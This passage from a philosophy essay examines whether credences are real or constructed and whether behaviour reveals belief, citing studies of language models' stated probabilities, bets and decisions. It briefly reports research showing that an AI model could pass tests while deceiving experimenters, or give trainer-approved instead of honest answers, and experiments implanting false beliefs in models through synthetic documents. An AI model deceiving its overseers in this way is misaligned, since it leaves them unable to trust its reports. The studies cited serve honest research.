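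A constructivist could answer that she isn't tied to expected utility theory and will use whichever theory best fits people's choices. I think this is her strongest option so far, but the theories that fit better usually add another factor, such as an attitude to risk. She can then fit the same choices with different credences by adjusting that factor.

### Which differences are only notation

Elliott agrees with Zynda that Ruth's credences could be 0.3 and 0.7 on one scale and 3.7 and 7.3 on another. He doesn't think this counts against realism, because a credence isn't a number. He suspects that credences are patterns of connections between brain cells, which we identify by what they do. The question for a realist is when two descriptions with different numbers describe the same state of mind.

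He compares six kinds of description that fit the same preferences. The table applies them to the umbrella.

| Description | Rain | Dry | Leave it | Take it | Who counts it as equivalent to the standard one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probabilities | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7 | 6 | Everyone |
| Probabilities times 10 | 3 | 7 | 70 | 60 | Scalar and structural realists, constructivists |
| Zynda's scale | 3.7 | 7.3 | 63 | 54 | Structural realists, constructivists |
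| 10 to the power of each probability | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Structural realists, constructivists |
| Squared probabilities, with a taste for risk | 0.09 | 0.49 | 7 | 6 | Constructivists |
| Utilities that depend on the weather | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 6 | Constructivists |

The fourth description uses multiplication where the standard one uses addition. Ruth raises each credence to the power of the matching utility and multiplies the results. In the fifth description, her credence in dry weather is only 0.49. But she is bold and gives the better outcome more weight than her credence warrants. If she takes the square root of 0.49 before multiplying, she gets 0.7 and leaves the umbrella at home as before.

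A *numerical* realist thinks that at most one set of numbers correctly describes Ruth's credences. Elliott finds this assumption in Hájek's reply to Zynda. Hájek argued that the laws of probability are part of the definition of the view that rational credences obey them, so Zynda's numbers don't qualify. Elliott accepts the definition, but it counts against Zynda only if Ruth's credences can't be accurately described both by numbers that obey the laws and by numbers that don't.

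*Scalar* realists think that only the ratios between credences matter. They note that if we multiply all of Ruth's credences by 10 and change nothing else, she makes the same choices. Multiplying them by 10 is therefore like changing from metres to centimetres.

Elliott defends *structural* realism, which goes further. We usually measure length on a scale where we add, so a two-metre plank laid end to end with a three-metre plank gives five metres. But we could label each plank with 10 to the power of its length, so that the planks measure 100 and 1,000, and multiply to get 100,000. This changes neither the planks nor which combinations are longer than others. Laws that mention length would be written differently on the new scale, but they would describe the same physical relationships. Elliott thinks that Zynda's scale and the multiplicative one are alternative notations for credence in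 the same way.

He needs a test that allows these changes of notation but not every change that preserves Ruth's preferences, or his view would collapse into constructivism. Expected utility theory lets any credences go with any utilities, and his test requires a new notation to preserve this independence. The notation must also translate each of the two by a fixed rule, so that a given old number always becomes the same new number.

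Zynda's scale passes, since 0.3 always becomes 3.7 and utilities stay the same. The description with a credence of 0.6 fails, because the utility of carrying the umbrella, which was 6, becomes 3 in rain and 10.5 in dry weather, and no fixed rule turns 6 into both. That description therefore gives Ruth a different psychology, in which the weather changes how much she cares about things. For the bold Ruth, we might say that her credence and her taste for risk *together* make up what the standard description calls her credence, but 0.49 on its own does not mean the same as 0.7.

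I think Elliott's test correctly separates equivalent theories from non-equivalent ones, but it can't show that realism is true. It identifies which descriptions of Ruth would really differ if there were something in her for them to describe. A constructivist can accept this classification and still deny that there is any fact about which of the non-equivalent theories is correct.

### The constructivist's convention

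The constructivist's best reply is to accept that choices leave Ruth's credence open and deny that anything is missing. Zero longitude runs through Greenwich by convention, and the constructivist can likewise adopt the convention of using utilities that don't depend on the state whenever such utilities fit her choices. Ruth's credence in rain is then 0.3, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* 0.6. The convention isn't arbitrary, because it gives the simplest description of what she does. Dennett thought that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data, and a constructivist could say the same of credences.

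The convention works well for the umbrella but badly for the insurance policy. Ruth will pay $500 for cover of $1,000, so on the simplest description her credence that she will fall ill is 0.5. Yet she says the chance is one in four, and she has good reason to want money more when she is ill. The constructivist could treat "$1,000 while ill" and "$1,000 while well" as different outcomes with different utilities. But then no prize can be the same whether she is ill or well, and Savage's method needs a prize that stays the same while we vary the event Ruth bets on.

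Constructivism also explains less. We say that Ruth left her umbrella at home because she thought it would probably stay dry. For a constructivist, this places her choice in a pattern with her other choices. If she then hears a forecast of rain, she takes the umbrella, brings in the washing and cancels a picnic. A realist can say that the forecast raised her credence in rain, and that this one state affected all three decisions. A constructivist can describe the new pattern but can't cite a credence as the common cause.

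### Assertion, surprise and new evidence

Ruth has dispositions besides those to make choices, and some of them seem to show directly that her credence in rain is nearer to 0.3 than to 0.6. For example, if her husband asks whether it will rain, she says "probably not".

But speaking is also a choice. Suppose we pay Ruth for the accuracy of her forecasts, under a scheme in which a person who values the payment equally in all weather does best by stating her true credence. If Ruth's credence in rain is 0.6, but the payment is worth 3.5 times as much to her in dry weather as in rain, she does best by stating 0.3. Her forecast is therefore ambiguous in the same way as her choice about the umbrella. An unpaid answer helps only if we assume that she is saying what she thinks, and that assumption connects belief with speech without relying on her preferences.

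Bradley suggests asking Ruth about her preferences instead of her credences, such as whether she would rather carry an umbrella on a rainy day or a dry one. If her utilities don't depend on the weather, she should be indifferent, and if they are 3 and 10.5, she should prefer the dry day. We could even measure the difference with Ramsey's coin. But Ruth can't choose the weather, and as Richard Jeffrey objected to Ramsey, persuading her that a coin toss could bring sunshine would change the beliefs we were trying to measure. Bradley answers that Ruth can tell us what she would prefer without believing this about the coin. This may well work, but it relies on her judgement about her own preferences rather than on choices that anyone could observe.

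Surprise is better evidence than choices in one respect, because people don't choose it for its benefits. If it rains, a person with a credence of 0.3 in rain will normally be more surprised than a person with a credence of 0.6, however much either cares about getting wet. Someone who insists that Ruth's credence is 0.6 could say that her surprise is distorted too, by exactly the amount needed to hide her real opinion. That is consistent, but it requires a second coincidence with no independent support. However, surprise is too rough a measure to distinguish a credence of 0.30 from one of 0.32.

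New evidence might seem to settle the matter. Suppose Ruth thinks dark clouds appear on 80% of mornings before rain and 20% of mornings before dry weather. After she sees dark clouds, a credence in rain of 0.3 should rise to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and a credence of 0.6 should rise to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86.

| After seeing clouds | Leave it | Take it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.3 has become 0.63, ordinary utilities | 3.68 | 6.00 |
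| Credence 0.6 has become 0.86, weather-dependent utilities | 2.50 | 4.07 |

Ruth now takes the umbrella on either description. Each number in the lower row is about 0.68 times the one above it, and the same would hold for any other option, so her choices after learning about the clouds still don't reveal which credence she started with.

The *frequency* of her choices may reveal more. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) proves that an observer can work out both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If the observer knows how the information relates to the states, one source is enough. The umbrella example shows roughly why. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 should expect clouds on 38% of mornings, while someone whose credence is 0.6 should expect them on 56%. If Ruth's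 choices show that she responds to clouds on 38% of mornings, that favours a credence of 0.3, provided that clouds appear about as often as she expects.

Other economists and philosophers have looked at events that people can influence. Ruth can't affect the weather, but she can exercise to reduce her risk of illness, and we can infer something about how much she minds being ill from how hard she works at it. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Jean Baccelli disputes the usual view that beliefs can be identified only when people have such influence. In another paper from that year, Baccelli argues that influence isn't generally enough either. Identifying beliefs from behaviour is therefore more feasible than the umbrella example suggests, but it depends on what else we assume about the person.

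A liberal dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel can use all of this evidence, because his view already counts surprise and private judgement among the dispositions that make up a belief. On that view, it can be a fact that Ruth thinks rain unlikely even if none of her choices would prove it, and her credence may be no more exact than her dispositions. To say the same, a constructivist would have to accept that credence has its own role in what Ruth feels and concludes, apart from her preferences.

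## Whether beliefs can be read off the behaviour of artificial agents

Artificial agents are a good test of whether behaviour settles what an agent believes, even for people who doubt that machines believe anything. Researchers can ask an artificial agent the same question a thousand times without it remembering, or give it a new goal every minute, and nobody can do either with Ruth. They can also record everything that happens inside the agent.

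### A robot and a sticky door

A world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to have each possible result, such as a 30% chance that a robot's push will open a sticky door. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that we can recover a world model from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change and depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent is a rule that picks an action, given a goal and what has happened so far. It doesn't need the consistent preferences that Savage required, but it does need to be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance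 of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

To find out what the robot's choices imply about the door, we offer it two ways to succeed. In both, the robot pushes the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push. It succeeds in the first way if the door opens at most *r* times, and in the second if the door opens more than *r* times. Its actions show which one it is pursuing. We then repeat the offer with different values of *r*.

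| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | What a perfect agent pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

A perfect agent changes sides between 2 and 3. It would do so only if each push had a chance of between about 0.26 and 0.36 of opening the door, so the switch tells us the probability to within a tenth. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about 0.01 wide. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If *P* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error is at most

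√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, the estimate from an agent with a δ of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps is off by at most 0.07. Even for a poor agent, with a δ of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.02 if the agent can handle goals of 10,001 steps. The bound is less useful for rare events. If a push opens the door once in a thousand times, the estimate may be off by many times the true value.

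The result doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. A robot that can push or pull the door only once needs to know which is more likely to open it, but it will make the same choice whether the chances are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that we may learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested the method on agents they had trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

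### Why both sides can claim the theorem

People who think that beliefs are patterns in behaviour can point out that the method uses only the agent's choices and works the same way whatever the agent is made of. It also avoids the problem that different credences can fit the same choices, because the experimenter sets the agent's goals and so knows them. We don't know Ruth's goals in that way.

Realists can reply that the theorem counts against the view that agents can behave intelligently without inner representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended this view, arguing that the world is its own best model. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can't be good at many long tasks unless it has learned accurate information about how its environment works. Its choices depend on its inner activity, so the information must be somewhere inside it.

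But information inside an agent isn't enough for belief in the realist's sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A robot run by a vast lookup table, like Block's conversing machine, could satisfy their assumptions if the table's entries were good enough. The method would then recover the 0.3 figure from the robot, although no entry in the table stands for the chance that the door will open.

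The theorem also doesn't apply to a robot that is badly wrong about the door, because that robot will fail at some of its goals. Yet we use beliefs partly to explain mistakes. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that covers mistaken agents. If we assume that an agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own world model*, the same method recovers that model, including its errors. They acknowledge that this assumes that the agent has a world model. So we can work out what a mistaken agent believes only if we already assume that it has beliefs, an assumption we don't need in order to work out what a successful agent must have learned.

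### One number behind sixteen answers

A language model is a program that developers train to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether crediting such models with degrees of belief helps predict what they do.

The researchers collected 500 cases in each of three domains. The questions were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one version of a survey experiment would produce higher answers than another. For every case, they asked nine models for 16 outputs: a numerical probability, two judgements on five-point scales and 13 decisions.

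One decision was simple, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came in matched sets. In one set, Smolin and Wilder told a model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another prompt, they told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient was sick and lose one point otherwise. An agent that maximises expected value will say yes in all three cases if its credence that the patient is sick is above 20%, and no if it is below.

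Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. They connected it with each yes-or-no decision by the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Every decision has its own α and β. Together these fix how high *z* must be before the model is more likely to say yes than no, and β fixes how sharply its answers change around that point. Suppose the point is 0.2. If β is 2, the model will recommend screening 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1. If β is 10, the figures are over 99% and under 1%.

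The formula's simplicity matters because a complicated enough formula could encode any set of answers in one number, much as the letter "F" could stand for a whole picture in Dennett's example. Smolin and Wilder also required β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Using more flexible curves, or two hidden numbers for each case, did not improve their predictions.

They estimated α and β from some cases and made predictions about others. They inferred *z* from a model's three judgements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. The weakest models scored much lower, though their decisions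 still tended to follow *z* loosely.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to kinds of question that the formula had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of posing a decision, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with two of the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the best models, the predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much worse, partly because these models responded differently to equivalent decisions, often requiring a higher *z* to accept a bet than to recommend the same thing under another description.

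An observer may not need all these questions. In Smolin and Wilder's results for the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other outputs combined. If chance were 0.50 and the other outputs together scored 0.90, the stated probability would score at least 0.86.

These results quantify what Dennett could only describe. Each model gave 8,000 answers in each domain, and 500 hidden numbers with a few dozen fitted values reproduce most of the best models' behaviour. By the interpretationist's standard, those models have beliefs about kidneys and werewolves.

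Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. One reason for doubt is that the model may have worked out its opinion from scratch each time, since every prompt contained the details of the case and told it to reason before answering. It would then have been disposed to form the belief without already having it.

Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. So the opinion that *z* measures seems to belong partly to the model and partly to a single conversation. Ruth may also change her mind as she thinks, but she keeps her conclusion after the conversation ends.

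### Betting against oneself

Earlier experiments had less favourable results. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured seven models' confidence that various events would happen, then let the models bet on those events at the odds of Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. No model's bets matched its measured confidence more than 79% of the time, and some strong models, including some in the GPT series, bet against their own confidence more often than not.

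In other experiments by Pal and colleagues, models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure, or had to respond to a user who said their answer was wrong. Most models looked up answers more often, and gave in to the user more readily, when they were less confident. But the relation was only moderate, and for some models and measures of confidence it was close to zero.

Even if the models revised their probabilities when they saw the market's odds, that wouldn't explain bets on the wrong side. A model that moves from 70% part of the way towards the market's 50% should still bet that the event will happen. Most of the models were also able to do the task, since nearly all of them bet on the right side when the event was the toss of a fair coin.

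Pal and colleagues also found that the direction of a model's bets hardly changed when they gave the model a different attitude to risk, so the models were following something fairly stable. This could have been a belief that the measures of confidence missed, or a habit such as backing the side with the longer odds, which happens to be the right policy for the fair coin. Pal and colleagues think it likely that their measures are partly at fault and that the models lack a fixed inner confidence.

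Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test for medical diagnosis that makes fewer assumptions about a model's preferences. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated probabilities left out. This holds however heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake.

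Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four kinds of diagnosis, using DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about who was ill beyond that in the stated probabilities, though usually not much. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at its higher setting and 15% for Llama. They also tested whether decisions changed in line with stated probabilities, and found only one clear violation among the 16 combinations.

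These findings conflict less than they seem. Yamin and colleagues agree with Smolin and Wilder that strong models' stated probabilities leave out little. Pal and colleagues set a stricter standard, because they compared each bet with the best bet for a given confidence, price and attitude to risk. Smolin and Wilder estimated from the data how each decision depends on *z*, so a model that consistently bets only at unusually good odds can still count as coherent. They also let models reason before stating a probability, whereas one of Pal and colleagues' measures came from a one-letter answer.

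Findings about capable models still conflict. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence generally rises with capability, while Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are more recent, so the betting experiment would be worth repeating with them.

### Honest answers and approved answers

Even if a model's statements and decisions fit together perfectly, both might misrepresent what it believes. Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated enough agent could pass their tests while deceiving the experimenter. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding models for true answers isn't guaranteed to prevent such deception.

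Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers can check its answers about the temperature, but they have no record of sunshine. An honest system reports its best guess about the sunshine, while another system gives whatever answer the trainers would judge to be true. The two may agree on every question in training, even if the trainers never make a mistake. According to Friedl and colleagues, training that responds only to a system's behaviour therefore cannot guarantee the honest one.

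This is a problem for an observer, but it doesn't refute dispositionalism. The two systems would answer differently in some possible situation, such as one in which the trainers would be wrong about the sunshine, so a dispositionalist can say that they have different dispositions, which the training never brought out. The proof does show that the behaviour we sample can fail to reveal this difference.

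### Four conditions on an inner state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for a language model's beliefs inside its network. We can pay people for accurate forecasts, but we can't pay a language model, and it's unclear that it would care about money. They also thought that language models did too little for us to interpret their behaviour as we interpret each other's. This second reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but we still don't know whether a model wants the points offered in a bet. Researchers can, however, read and change any number in a model's network, and run it again with no memory of the last attempt.

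A common tool for this is a probe, a small separate program that takes in some of a model's inner activity and classifies the sentence the model is processing as true or false. Using one is rather like inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is reading. Researchers train a probe on sentences they already know to be true or false, but it may learn to detect something that merely accompanies truth in those sentences.

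Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for an inner state to count as a belief, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate about things the model has had a chance to learn. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, marking truth in the same way whether the subject is geography or medicine. And the model must use the state to produce its output.

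The condition about use matters most to the dispute over instrumentalism. Herrmann and Levinstein agree with dispositionalists that a record the system never uses isn't a belief. But they also note that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation of truth. They look for one in language models because the behavioural evidence is poor and the evidence from inside the models is unusually good.

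### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers have also tried to give models false beliefs and then compared the models' behaviour with their internal activity. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in a version of the language model Llama. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a move to a new league. Others were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most outrageous included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

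Of the methods compared, the most successful was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Putting a persuasive statement of the claim in the model's instructions was less successful, and altering parts of the network directly worked poorly throughout.

One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is about 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. These tests fit Evans's account of belief, because they show whether a piece of information can serve many projects. Both the instructed and the trained models usually passed, except on the most outrageous claims.

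The two methods produced different results when the experimenters challenged the models. They told each model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had another language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The instructed models often abandoned the claim, while the trained ones mostly kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method, in which researchers train models to adopt claims that appear in their instructions. This works better than instructions alone, but these models also tend to abandon the claim when someone keeps arguing against it.

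Slocum and colleagues then trained a probe on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe classified most of these claims as true in both the instructed and the trained models, so it missed a difference that a few turns of argument had revealed. This counts against the hope that internal evidence will always overrule behaviour.

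Slocum and colleagues did find a difference with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones in a smaller model, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but in the models trained on documents it couldn't tell the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge.

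Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the models secretly disbelieved the claims that the stricter probe detected, including those the models defended in argument. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. An inner difference counts as disbelief only if it has some of the effects of disbelief, such as making the model hesitate or avoid relying on the claim. This is Herrmann and Levinstein's condition about use again, and checking whether it is met requires evidence about what the model would do.

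The hardest case to classify is a model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. Schwitzgebel could describe this as in-between belief, like Juliet's opinion about race and intelligence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model has stored two conflicting claims and that the task determines which one it retrieves. Researchers could look for the two stored claims in a language model, though not in Juliet.

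### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel himself thinks language models can't fully match the stereotype of a believer unless they have conscious experiences, because the stereotype includes feelings such as surprise. He has suggested the term "belief*" for what they might have without consciousness. A system believes* something if it has the behavioural and cognitive dispositions that go with believing it, whether or not it feels anything. By this standard, the model trained on documents about baking believes* that 450°F is the normal temperature for a cake.

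The term "belief*" is useful because it lets us describe what these systems do without deciding whether they are conscious. But it raises the same difficulty as cognitive dispositions. If drawing a conclusion requires one state to produce another, we have to look inside a system before we can say that it believes* anything. If drawing a conclusion doesn't require this, even Block's lookup table has beliefs*.

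A realist would ask for an experiment that changes one inner state and nothing else. Suppose researchers found activity in a model that rises and falls with Smolin and Wilder's hidden number. They could raise that activity from the level for a 10% chance of kidney disease to the level for 30%, without altering the patient's details. If the activity is the model's belief, the model should now state a higher probability, recommend screening if the threshold is 20%, and accept the bet that pays four points. A single state would then cause all three answers. The constructivist about credence couldn't supply such a common cause for Ruth when she heard the forecast of rain.

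Richens and colleagues point to a risk of circularity in experiments of this kind. We expect the altered model to respond sensibly to the change only if we assume it already uses a world model to guide its actions. The experiment could still count against realism, because the stated probability might depend on one state and the bet on another, with the two agreeing only because training had rewarded both for accuracy. In that case, Smolin and Wilder's single number would predict the model's answers just as well, but nothing inside the model would correspond to it.

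## Whether truth matters only as a means to an agent's goals

Suppose Ruth believes that her train leaves at 9:10. We can ask what makes this a good belief to have, which is a separate question from what the belief consists in. We might say it is good because it is true, or because her evidence supports it. An instrumentalist says it is good because it gets her to work on time. The instrumentalist can still advise Ruth to check the timetable, but thinks truth and evidence matter only because they usually help people get what they want.

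### The shipowner and the train robbers

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts by reflecting that it has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

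Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralised version of evidentialism, the view that we should believe what our evidence supports.

Clifford's own argument is largely about consequences. In a passage that The Spectator quoted in January 1877, he admits that an unsupported belief may do no great harm and may even be true. But he argues that holding it makes a person more credulous, and that a society of credulous people would lose the habit of testing things and "sink back into savagery". This is a good argument for cultivating the habit of testing beliefs, but it doesn't establish that holding an unsupported belief is always wrong, since a dying man's comforting belief is unlikely to make anyone credulous.

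William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He accepted that evidence should settle the questions it can settle, but made an exception for what he called genuine options. A genuine option is a momentous and unavoidable choice between two hypotheses that both strike the person as real possibilities. James measured how "live" a hypothesis is by how willing someone is to act on it, and he came close to Bain's definition of belief by saying that willingness to act irrevocably is, in practice, belief.

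James argued that finding truth and avoiding error are different aims, and that evidence can't tell us how to weigh them. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false one costs *c*, and suspending judgement is worth 0. Believing something that has a probability of *p* is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Someone who thinks a false belief is 19 times as bad as a true belief is good should believe only what is more than 95% probable. Someone who weighs them equally should believe whatever is more likely than not. James thought that people like Clifford were simply very afraid of being fooled.

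He also argued that some beliefs help make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a train of brave passengers because each passenger expects that, if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else backs him up. If each believed that the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would attempt the robbery.

Neither argument shows that truth matters only as a means. The formula assumes that truth and error both matter and asks only how much. On the train, the useful belief is also the true one once enough passengers hold it, so James didn't have to choose between truth and usefulness. (His later view that the true is the expedient would have removed the choice altogether.)

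### True and true*

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich assumed that beliefs are brain states, and that a brain state is true or false only given a rule that assigns it a truth condition. Our intuitions favour one rule, but there are countless others, each defining a property that resembles truth, which we can call truth*.

Stich then asked whether anyone should value true beliefs for their own sake. He thought most people would say no once they saw that the ordinary rule is one of many and that they inherited it from their culture. He also denied that true beliefs are always the most useful. In his example, Harry dies in a plane crash because he was right about when his flight left.

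The argument applies to the morning when Ruth's train derails. Suppose a rule for assigning truth conditions to brain states matches the ordinary one except on days when the 9:10 is going to derail. On those days, it swaps the truth conditions of the state that normally means the train leaves at 9:10 and the state that normally means it leaves at 9:30. On most days, the beliefs that are true under this rule, or true*, are the same as the true ones. On the day of the derailment, the true* belief makes Ruth leave home too late to catch the train, whereas with the true belief she catches it and dies. If we value beliefs only for what they do for us, we seem to have more reason to want true* ones.

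One problem is that Ruth can't try to have true* beliefs unless she can find out which trains will derail. If she could find that out, she could keep her true belief about the departure time and stay at home. Stich could answer that he was asking which beliefs are useful, not how to get them.

A better objection is that the true* belief can frustrate Ruth's other goals. Suppose that on the day of the derailment she is standing safely on a bridge and wants to film the train pulling out. The true* belief would make her switch her camera on at 9:30 and miss the departure. We designed the new rule for a passenger who wants to survive, and we would need other rules for other goals. Beliefs that are true by the ordinary rule, however, help with nearly all goals. This was the idea behind success semantics, and it suggests that our preference for ordinary truth is more than a cultural habit.

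That answers Stich's doubts about truth as a means, but not his doubts about valuing it for itself. Many people would rather know that their friends despise them than be happily deceived, even if the deception lasted for life. Stich can accept that these people care about truth, but he would deny that people who don't are making a mistake.

### A spoiled ending

Epistemic instrumentalism is the related view that we have reason to believe in line with our evidence because doing so serves our goals. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, contrast it with intrinsicalism, the view that it is a basic fact that we ought to believe what the evidence supports. Instrumentalism appeals to philosophers who want to explain reasons in terms that scientists could also use, because whether something helps a person reach a goal is an ordinary factual question.

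The American philosopher Thomas Kelly raised the best-known objection in 2003. He didn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and none of his goals depended on being right about it. Yet if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reason to believe it, just as strong as if he had gone looking for the evidence.

In other cases, a person wants *not* to know. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses Max, who missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it shouts to him that a character died. Believing this will spoil Max's evening, but he seems to have every reason to believe it.

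Some instrumentalists answer that accurate beliefs always serve some goal. In Müller and Díaz's summary, Hilary Kornblith argues that people have to weigh costs and benefits whatever their goals are. Someone choosing between two toasters needs to know what each would do for her, so she needs a mind that generally produces true beliefs. Mark Schroeder argues that beliefs are so interconnected that any error might spread. If Mary is wrong about how many moons Jupiter has, this may lead to other errors, until she has trouble buying shoes. Her desire for new shoes therefore gives her a reason to have a true belief about Jupiter's moons.

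Even if Schroeder is right that this reason exists, it looks far too weak. Mary may have overwhelming evidence about Jupiter's moons, while the chance that an error about them will affect her shoe shopping is minute. The strength of her reason to believe should depend on the evidence, not on that chance. Kornblith's argument supports having a reliable mind, but one lapse about a television series won't make Max's mind unreliable.

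Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen accepts more of Kelly's objection. He thinks that evidence by itself only permits a belief, and that we ought to form the belief if we also have practical reasons to find out the truth. Someone whose lawn treatment might harm the environment has such reasons. On this view, Kelly does nothing wrong if he ignores the evidence that Russell was left-handed. That is harder to accept if he looks at the evidence and concludes that Russell was right-handed than if he forms no opinion.

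Michelle Dyke appeals instead to the goals of communities. On her view, Max has reasons to believe what the evidence supports because he belongs to groups that need their members to do so and have this as an aim. Willoughby objects that belonging to a community with sexist aims doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue them, so Dyke still has to explain how a group's goals give its members reasons.

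### A goal nobody has to want

Willoughby's own proposal starts with the example of health. A person who has never thought about being healthy still has reason to eat vegetables, because health helps her do nearly everything else she wants, such as building a career or dancing. Willoughby calls health an *embedded* goal, meaning one that promotes a wide variety of a person's other goals. A wish to go for a walk may pass with her mood, but the goal of being healthy stays because it depends on facts about what helps people.

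People can have an embedded goal without being able to think of it. A child playing her first game of chess wants to win, so she has reason to castle early, even though she doesn't know castling exists. This answers the objection that instrumentalism would make rational belief impossible for young children, who have no concept of evidence and so can't want to follow it.

According to Willoughby, believing in line with the evidence is one of our most deeply embedded goals. It helps us find coffee, plan for next year and earn other people's trust, and we can't foresee which facts will matter later. Someone might one day win a million dollars by knowing the state beverage of Delaware. Willoughby thinks that none of these benefits has to be present in every case, and that earlier instrumentalists went wrong by looking for one that was.

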